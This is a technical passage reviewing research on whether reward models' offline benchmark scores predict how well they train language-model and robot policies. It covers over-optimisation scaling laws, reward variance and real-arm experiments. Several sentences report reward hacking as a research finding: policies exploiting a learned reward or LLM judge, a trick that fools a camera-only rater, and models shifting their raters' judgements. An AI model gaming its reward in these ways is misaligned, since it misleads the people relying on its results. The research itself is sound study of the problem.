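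$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\beta S_1}}{e^{\beta S_1}+e^{\beta S_2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_{i,t}$$

Here *r*ᵢ,ₜ is the true reward at step *t* of clip *i*, and *H* is the number of steps. A larger β makes the labeller pick the better clip more reliably. A γ below 1 makes early steps count for less, as if the labeller mainly remembered the end of the clip.

| Labeller | Behaviour |
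|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random by the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle but reverses 10% of answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so in a 25-step clip the first step counts for 8% of the last |

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle and with the labellers that skip or declare ties, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken labellers. On a four-legged walking task, skipping and declaring ties gave better results than the oracle. An experiment with an oracle therefore avoids the most damaging errors, though it is not always a best case.

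On simple tasks, human labels can work nearly as well as synthetic labels generated by a program. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on simulated robot tasks were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones for a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q*bert, however, agents trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

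All six simulated labellers in *B-Pref* base their labels on the true reward, whereas the Breakout annotator wanted something else. These programs also read the simulator's state directly, so a spoon held up to the camera can't fool them. A person who sees only the video might approve of the trick, and live feedback would then reinforce it. Simulated labels are also faster. In the Atari experiments they arrived after every round, while human labels came about every six hours, during which the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps.

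These labellers also don't change their standards as the policy improves. The program that Kharyal and colleagues used to simulate ratings for online feedback is a partial exception. It divides poor attempts into fine grades early in training and merges those grades once better attempts appear, but it still assigns each grade by the true return.

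## Language-model experiments on whether benchmark scores predict training results

Language models write answers in seconds and need no physical reset between trials, so researchers can run full training with many reward models and compare the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and repeated each combination three times, for 156 runs in total. With this many runs, researchers can calculate how well an offline score predicts the training result, whereas the failures in Feeding and Reacher showed only that the two can disagree.

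In this setting, the language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a complete answer is the action. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### A benchmark checked against human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built from two kinds of proxy task. One uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. The other uses 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems, and 32 sampled answers to each. The benchmark scores reward models on 12 metrics across 12 domains.

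The researchers then trained a language model with each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and its highest-scoring answer to each prompt was labelled "chosen" and paired with a randomly selected "rejected" one. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen answers, produced one new model per reward model. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the new models' answers without knowing which model was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

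The best of the nine trained models scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. On the usual Elo scale, this means that voters would prefer it to the starting model about 55% of the time. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, at 340 billion parameters, produced no measurable improvement.

Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the training outcome best, while the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations had almost no relation to it. Frick and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to check whether a reward model ranked 20 language models in the right order overall. Errors on individual answers can average out in such a ranking, but training relies on the scores of individual answers. The result therefore doesn't count against Kendall's correlation in robotics benchmarks, which use it to assess the order of individual attempts.

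A reward model's scores in its weakest domains predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak domain. The main correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had dozens of combinations of metric and domain to choose from. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome, but the researchers had picked all nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little.

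DPO also trained the policy on a fixed set of answers from the starting model. The policy could not search for answers that the reward model overrates, so the experiment tested how well the reward model judges ordinary answers more than how well it resists exploitation.

### Picking the best sample and reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared two uses of a reward model. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

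The first use was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This correlation is high, but the test closely resembles the benchmark, since both require choosing among a few answers from unmodified language models. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

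The second use was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor training results, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single score, and these had started from a different language model than the policy had. Training the reward model and the policy on different kinds of prompts also hurt. In both cases, the policy probably produced answers that the reward model was less well trained to score. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model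 instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other experiments also found that benchmark scores can be poor predictors of training results. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better trained model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted results for individual users' preferences better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one data set, verdict accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with training results, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the reasons. Accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, so it could hardly distinguish between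 these reward models.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised more strongly against a learned reward. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

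They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the old one and grows as the two move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The fitted curves for the gold reward are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

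where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both depend on the reward model and its data, and they differ between the two methods. For best-of-N sampling, KL is log N − (N − 1)/N.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, drawing 16 samples gives a KL of 1.8 and a *d* of 1.35, so the gold reward is 1.35 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.99. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples. In this example, best-of-16 stops well before the decline, which may be another reason benchmark scores predicted its results so well. Reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods.

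The best-of-N formula was chosen using data on up to 1,000 samples and then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Using larger proxy reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early.

One prompt in these experiments was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold reward was much lower (−0.34). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. The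 gold model also applies the same standards throughout, whereas language models can shift their human raters' judgements.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-like methods, which train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

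$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the allowed KL. Moving further from the starting policy helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%.

The formula fitted the results closely, but with the smallest reward model, plain log *M* fitted almost as well. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the tests involved selecting or reweighting existing answers. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and policy training to future work.

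### Repeated rounds of feedback

Gao and colleagues also predicted that fresh feedback would help. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gold reward of β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models. In each round, a gold model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round no longer collapsed, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

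Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This also gave the reward model four times as much data, but using only the latest 1,000 prompts still clearly beat a single round, so fresh comparisons helped even without the extra data. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Restarting the policy each round was more reliable, which fits poorly with the prediction by Gao and colleagues, which assumes continuous progress.

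In repeated rounds of RLHF, the policy's answers become training data for the next reward model, so the policy can influence what will earn reward later. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) therefore treats the process as a game. To address the problem, it proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model is to retraining.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of training for a chat product with real users. At version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic predicted a win rate above 70% for the new version, but users' engagement fell. A second reward model, trained on internal traffic, gave a very different result, and the developers took this disagreement as a sign of over-optimisation. They have since capped the predicted win rate.

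### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Training can also go badly with a reward that ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the learned reward for answer *y*, and r̄ is its average over the policy's answers. The variance is low if the policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same reward.

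Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and we have two language models, one fluent and one barely trained. The fluent model's chance of writing gibberish is too small to matter.

| Answer | True reward | Reward A | Reward B | Fluent model's share | Barely trained model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 40% | 30% |
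| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0% | 60% |

Reward A puts all the answers in the right order, but it uses almost its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else. Reward B wrongly prefers wrong answers to vague ones. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and training changes that weight at the rate π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − r̄). The average true reward then starts to grow at the rate

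$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(R(y)-\bar R\big),$$

where *R* is the true reward and R̄ its average.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance, fluent model | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| Initial growth of true reward, fluent model | 0.0017 | 0.018 |
| Reward variance, barely trained model | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Initial growth of true reward, barely trained model | 0.20 | 0.12 |

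The fluent model at first improves almost eleven times as fast with the less accurate reward, but the barely trained model improves faster with the more accurate one because it still has to learn not to produce gibberish. Since the better reward depends on the policy being trained, a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot identify it.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all rewards by a constant *c* multiplies the variance by *c*², so they put rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

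In their main experiment, they trained a language model with five learned rewards and with a compressed version of the true reward that preserved every ranking. The compressed reward was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with learned rewards that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those rewards correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two.

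These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of them designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. The less accurate rewards also had an advantage only early in training. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner than those from training on the true reward, and the policy's true reward could decline. In another experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in that model's reward but not the largest rise in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

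Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors help training. If a policy often gives mediocre answers and rarely gives excellent ones, training it with a correct reward can make it favour the mediocre answers for a long time. Scoring those answers too low prevents this.

The same mechanism can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues gave a language model prompts with two constraints on the answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could learn only that one if it was rewarded 0.5 for each constraint it met, but it learned both if it was rewarded only for meeting both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

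### Evaluation without a ground truth

Most of these experiments rely on a gold model, which engineers training on real human preferences don't have. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that they usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of preferences instead.

Shang and colleagues adapted accuracy to the policy, using only preference labels and samples of the policy's answers. Their measure doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average score, since training will generally not make such an answer more likely. This usually predicted the results of their training runs better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings, so the measure is still a weak basis for choosing a reward model. Reward variance needs no labels, but it can't be used to tell whether the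 policy is improving or getting worse.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement with the consensus of other language models as the reward, in place of agreement with the correct answers. Training with this reward raised a small policy's score on a maths test by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when the reward used the correct answers and 1.5 points when it used the policy's own most frequent answer. The policy repeats its own mistakes, whereas different models make partly different ones. It also helps that the maths problems have definite answers on which models can agree. On two other tests, the consensus reward slightly lowered the small policy's scores.

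*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a language model's judgements as the reward. On checkable tasks, results were comparable to those of label-based training, but prolonged optimisation led to reward hacking. Stopping early or adding a few true labels reduced the hacking. A substitute for true labels may therefore work in a short training run but fail in a longer one.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to judge software agents when checking the true outcome is too slow, expensive or destructive. The judge sees only a transcript of the agent's actions and the responses it received. The paper counts failures judged as successes separately from overall agreement, because two judges can agree with the true outcome equally often while one makes more of these errors.

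### What carries over to robots

Robot researchers can also test a reward model on attempts by the policy it will train. If a progress model scores every attempt by the current policy between 0.48 and 0.52, training will probably be slow even if the model ranks the attempts correctly, and researchers can check for this without labels. The result on partial credit is a reason for caution with progress rewards, since a robot that already grasps the spoon easily might not learn to do more than that. Progress scores did speed up learning in RoboReward's simulations, so the effect of partial credit probably depends on how hard the later stages are for the starting policy.

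The numbers are much less likely to carry over to robots. A language model's task ends after a single answer to a prompt, so early mistakes can't lead to unfamiliar states later, and a reward can't arrive a few steps too early. Researchers can repeat a prompt exactly, but a robot's scene changes with every attempt and someone has to reset it. Grippers also wear out, so the same policy may do worse over time even if its reward function hasn't changed. Best-of-16 sampling, which keeps one answer and discards fifteen, has no direct physical counterpart because a robot can't undo its failed attempts.

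## Real-robot experiments on whether offline scores predict learning

Two studies from 2026 used physical robot arms to test whether a reward model with a better offline score trains a better policy, and they disagreed. *RoboReward* calls accuracy on held-out recordings "an effective signal" of how well a policy will learn. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline scores can identify a broken reward but don't reliably rank good ones.

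Both studies used the same type of learning algorithm, diffusion steering (DSRL), so the algorithm type doesn't explain the difference. DSRL starts with a policy that was trained on demonstrations and produces each movement by refining random noise. It leaves that policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller network to choose the noise. The robot therefore has some skill from the start, and training on a real arm can take less than an hour.

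### RoboReward's experiments

The simulated experiment used three manipulation tasks from Robomimic. The developers trained a vision-language model to grade videos of whole attempts from 1 to 5, using labels computed from the simulator's reward. They compared copies of the model saved at several stages of this training, along with the original model, which had not been trained to grade these tasks. They measured each model's mean absolute error on held-out attempts, then used it to train policies until learning levelled off. Across the three tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it was 0.83.

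The real-robot experiment used a WidowX arm and two tasks: putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. The robot received one reward at the end of each attempt, from a person (1 for success, 0 otherwise), RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps (at least 85 attempts), followed by 20 test trials.

| Source of the reward | Error on RoboRewardBench | Success, monkey on towel | Success, open drawer |
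|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The choice of reward model clearly affected learning here, especially on the monkey task. But a comparison of two learned rewards is weak evidence of how well benchmark scores predict learning in general, since the better-scoring model would train the better policy half the time even if the scores were unrelated to learning. On the benchmark's recordings of WidowX arms, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.530, against 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 1.000 for Gemini Robotics-ER. If offline error predicts learning, GPT-5 mini should train a better policy than either of them, but nobody tested this.

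Some of Gemini's mistakes suggest why the policies trained on its scores did badly. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When the developers asked it to describe the videos, it reported a firm grasp and a pull in the failed drawer attempt, as if it had filled in how such a task usually goes. Learning is sensitive to such errors because a 5 for a closed drawer rewards the failure as much as a success.

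### The design of The Right Kind of Wrong

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues mainly wanted to know which recorded failures are worth collecting to improve a reward model. They compared four sources:

| Source | How the failures arise | Recordings per task | Cost of each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided arm | An operator moves the arm through a failure, puts the objects back and replays the motion on camera | 5 | Highest |
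| Policy rollouts | The pretrained policy π₀ attempts the task | About 20 | About half as much |
| Human video | A person fails at the task with their own hands in the same scene | 20 | Much lower |
| Simulation | Software alters a successful demonstration in a reconstruction of the scene, for example by releasing the object early | 30 | Lowest, once the scene exists |

Each recording has a label from 0 (no real progress) to 1 (complete) in steps of 0.2. People assigned the labels, except in simulation, where software counted the milestones reached. The researchers then adapted Robometer separately to each source, using the same successful robot demonstrations each time.

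For the offline test, the researchers recorded 50 rollouts of each of the five tasks, half by the policy π₀.₅ and half by the policy MolmoAct2, and had people label all 250. They averaged a reward model's progress scores over each rollout and compared these averages with the human labels, using Kendall's correlation for ranking and ROC-AUC for success detection.

The researchers trained π₀ on the real arm for three of the tasks: taking the lid off a pot, pouring, and stacking cups. They trained it with the original Robometer and with each of the four adapted versions, which makes 15 pairs of reward and task. All runs for a task began with the same warm-up data and lasted the same number of steps. The researchers then tested each policy in 20 blind trials, in random order and with matched starting positions.

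The original Robometer led to an average success rate of 40%, and the adapted versions led to averages between 60% and 73.3%. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but each average covers only 60 trials, and chance could easily produce a difference of 44 successes against 36. The sources that take less effort may therefore be as good as hand-guided failures.

Much of the gain over the original Robometer comes from cup stacking. π₀ stacked the cups in 45% of trials without further training, but in only 5% after training with the original Robometer. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the reward model predicted about 0.5 progress before the robot had moved anything. A reward that kept cup stacking at 45% and matched the original Robometer on the other two tasks would have raised the average from 40% to 53%.

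Over the 15 pairs, the policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the ranking score (p = 0.139) and 0.24 with the success-detection score (p = 0.391). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. For example, in a recording of a failed pour that people had labelled 0.4, the cup's motion alone raised the original Robometer's score to 0.77. The version adapted to simulated failures gave similar scores on that recording, but the policy trained with it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original.

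### How much 15 points can show

A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation *r* from *n* points is Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of }z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 15, *z* is 0.42 with a standard error of 0.29. The 95% interval for *z* is −0.14 to 0.99, which converts to a correlation between −0.14 and 0.76. For the correlation of 0.24, the interval is −0.31 to 0.67. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 15 independent points and these come from five reward models on the same three tasks.

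The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RoboReward's correlation of 0.83 lies just outside the interval for the other study's 0.40, but it is also uncertain. If it also came from 15 independent points, its interval would be 0.55 to 0.94, and the difference between the two correlations would have a p-value of about 0.06.

Both studies also pooled three tasks into one correlation, which can be stronger or weaker than the correlation within each task. In the following invented example, an engineer tests three rewards on an easy task and three on a hard one.

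| Case | Easy task: offline scores | Easy task: success | Hard task: offline scores | Hard task: success | Correlation within each task | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 95%, 90%, 85% | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 35%, 30%, 25% | −1 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 80%, 85%, 90% | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 20%, 25%, 30% | 1 | 0.13 |

In case A, the pooled correlation is almost perfect because the easy task has both higher offline scores and higher success rates. But choosing a reward by its offline score would give the worst policy on both tasks. In case B, choosing this way would give the best reward every time, but the pooled correlation doesn't show this because the tasks differ in difficulty. An engineer normally trains a policy for a particular task, so the correlation within tasks is the one that matters.

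*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) addresses the same problem for policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations. More demonstrations can improve both the offline measure and the success rate, so the two may correlate even if the offline measure adds no information beyond the number of demonstrations. The study first simulates how large a correlation the number of demonstrations alone would produce. It then subtracts each group's average from both variables and recomputes the correlation. With each task as a group, the same subtraction gives a correlation of −1 in case A and 1 in case B. Applying it to the 15 pairs from the Franka arm would show whether the offline scores can be used to choose between rewards for one task.

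A single point can also create a correlation. If two measures are uncorrelated across fourteen pairs, adding one pair that lies three standard deviations below the average on both raises the correlation to 0.38. In Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' data, the original Robometer on cup stacking is the only pair that does badly on both measures. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a study of offline measures for policies, uses a helpful safeguard. It accepts a correlation only if the sign stays the same whichever policy is left out and the correlation survives a correction for the number of measures tested.

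### Why the two correlations differ

The range of reward quality is probably the most important difference. RoboReward's simulated experiment ran from a model with no relevant training to fully trained ones. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared five versions of a model that was already good. If the underlying relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, reducing the spread of offline scores to a fraction *u* of its former size changes a correlation *r* to

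$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

Halving the spread of offline scores lowers a correlation of 0.83 to 0.60, and cutting the spread to 30% of its original size lowers the correlation to 0.41. A narrower range could account for the whole gap between the two studies, but their spreads can't be compared directly because they used different offline measures.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also chose their reward models on the benchmark whose predictive value they later examined. For each source, they took the amount of data and the random seed with the best offline result. This narrowed the range even further, since every adapted model in the comparison was the best of its group. It also inflated some scores more than others, because some sources had more candidates. Hand-guided failures had three candidates (one amount of data with three seeds), while human video had nine (three amounts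 with three seeds each). If all candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by independent chance, the best of three would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of nine 1.49.

The offline scores varied with the amount of data used for adaptation. Adapting Robometer to ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as adapting it to five hand-guided recordings, but adapting it to twenty rollouts was worse than no adaptation. Training also lasted longer with more data, so either could be the cause. Running the robot with some of these worse models would have widened the range of offline scores and better tested whether they predict learning.

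Another difference is that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues combined the model's progress score with a human label at every step, whereas the model's grade was the only reward in RoboReward's experiments with learned rewards. The human label was −1 until the attempt succeeded and 0 at success. If the two were added, a useless progress model that scored every frame 0.5 would produce a reward of −0.5 for each unfinished step and 0.5 for success, so the best policy would still finish as soon as it could. The human label may therefore make learning depend less on the progress model's quality, which would weaken any correlation between the two.

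The human label also makes the cup-stacking result harder to explain. A constant score of 0.5 wouldn't favour failure, so either the model scored some unfinished states much higher than others or the training went wrong for a reason unrelated to the reward. A run with only the human label would have helped distinguish these explanations and would have shown how much the progress scores contributed on the other tasks.

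The offline tests also differed. RoboReward's held-out attempts came from the same simulated tasks as the training, and the policy received exactly the tested grade as its reward. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested their models on rollouts of two other policies, which is closer to how an engineer would use a public benchmark but is less informative about the mistakes π₀ makes while learning. Averaging progress over a recording, like summing it, can misrank attempts. A failure that climbs to 0.6 in the first fifth of the recording and stays there averages 0.54, while a success that climbs steadily to 1 averages 0.5.

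Noise from the 20 trials matters less than one might expect. A success rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. Random error in one variable multiplies the correlation by

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}},$$

where *V* is the variance of the true success rates and *N* the variance due to the trials. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, this turns 0.83 into about 0.74. To reduce 0.83 to 0.40, the noise variance would need to be more than three times the true variance, which is implausible for success rates that ranged from 5% to 100%. Within one task, where several rewards may lead to similar success rates, the trials blur the comparison much more.

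Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used one random seed for all their learning runs, so a poor result could come from either a bad reward or an unlucky training run, and more trials wouldn't show which.

Training in simulation rather than on hardware may itself affect the results. RoboReward's simulated policies trained until they stopped improving, while those on the real arm trained for only 10,000 steps. A success rate after a fixed number of steps depends partly on how fast a policy learns, and a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward, as Razin and colleagues found with language models. But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of hardware. Repeating the Robomimic experiment with five good reward models, instead of a mix of good and bad ones, would be a cheap way to test how much of the gap remains in simulation.

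### Robometer's results

Liang and colleagues also report both kinds of score. They trained π₀ using DSRL on a Franka arm, with either Robometer or RoboReward 4B as the reward model. One task was to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The other was to put a piece of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model provided both progress scores and success detection, so people only had to reset the scene. Success rates come from 20 trials, and the counts of correct and false success detections come from training.

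| Reward model | Offline ranking (Kendall) | Correct success calls | False success calls | Success, bowl | Success, corn and lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 6 | 45 | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 0.64 | 18 | 0 | 85% | 70% |

False detections of success seem to explain most of the difference. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. In the two-stage task, π₀ tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this as a success, so the task moved on to the lid, and the policy trained with RoboReward kept dropping corn into the dish rack. These errors would have done much less damage if a human had labeled success, as in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' experiment.

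Part of the gap may arise because RoboReward's developers trained it to grade complete attempts, but Liang and colleagues used it to score attempts in progress and to decide when to stop them. Robometer has a separate output trained to detect success.

The better offline ranking did go with better learning here, but it is unclear which benchmark better predicts learning. RoboRewardBench puts RoboReward 8B well ahead of the 4B model, while Liang and colleagues' own ranking test puts it slightly behind, with 0.47 for the 8B model and 0.50 for the 4B. They ran only the 4B model on the robot. Training with both would have tested which benchmark's ordering matches learning.

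The same team varied the reward model more systematically in simulation. They trained the same three versions of Robometer as in their ablations, but on simulated demonstrations. The ranking scores on unseen tasks were 0.63 with progress labels only, 0.74 with comparisons added and 0.92 with failed attempts as well. They then trained policies from scratch on two of those tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five seeds for each reward. Policies learned fastest with the third version, needing between a quarter and a half of the experience they needed with a simple success reward. The team chose tasks that a success reward eventually solves almost every time, so the experiment measures learning speed and doesn't show whether a better offline score leads to a better final policy.

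Liang and colleagues also used the rewards to train policies offline on a small SO-101 arm, from a mix of good and failed recordings. Robometer's average success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative, while RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only for success. For each reward, the researchers tried three discount factors and reported the best saved policy. This treats the rewards equally, but it probably raises all the success rates above what an engineer would get without such a search.

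*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a particularly clean version of this design. It labels the same 150 demonstrations from a Franka arm with each reward model and trains every policy with the same algorithm and settings, so only the reward labels differ. However, Shin and colleagues found in simulation that a constant reward can do as well as the true one when the recordings show competent behaviour. Because the data here are demonstrations, the design needs a constant reward as a control. Each policy also gets only 10 trials per task, so its measured success rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

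### Robo-Dopamine's results

How a policy uses a reward model can matter as much as the model's accuracy. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the progress made between two moments in an attempt, using views from several cameras and an image of the goal. It correctly classified 92.8% of 180 real rollouts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.

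They then used the model for learning on 10 simulated and 8 real tasks, after adapting it to each new task with one demonstration.

| Method | Success, simulated tasks | Success, real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, success reward only | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, progress reward added | 81.0% | 95.2% |

In simulation, the progress reward hardly changed final performance, but it cut the attempts needed to reach most of that performance from 560 to 395. On the real arms, it raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. The reward may not account for the whole gain, because the real-robot baseline was a separately published training system and a person assisted during training. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a reward that adds little in simulation will add little on hardware.

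On three real tasks, Tan and colleagues kept the pretrained reward model and removed parts of the method around it:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Progress estimated only from one moment to the next | 70.0% |
| No adaptation to the task | 63.2% |
| No shaping term that preserves the best policy | 41.3% |

The last row concerns potential shaping. The full method adds it to a reward of 1 for completing the task, with estimated progress Φ as the potential. The obvious alternative drops the discount factor and rewards the plain increase in progress, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Added up with discounting over an endless attempt, the plain increases come to

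$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

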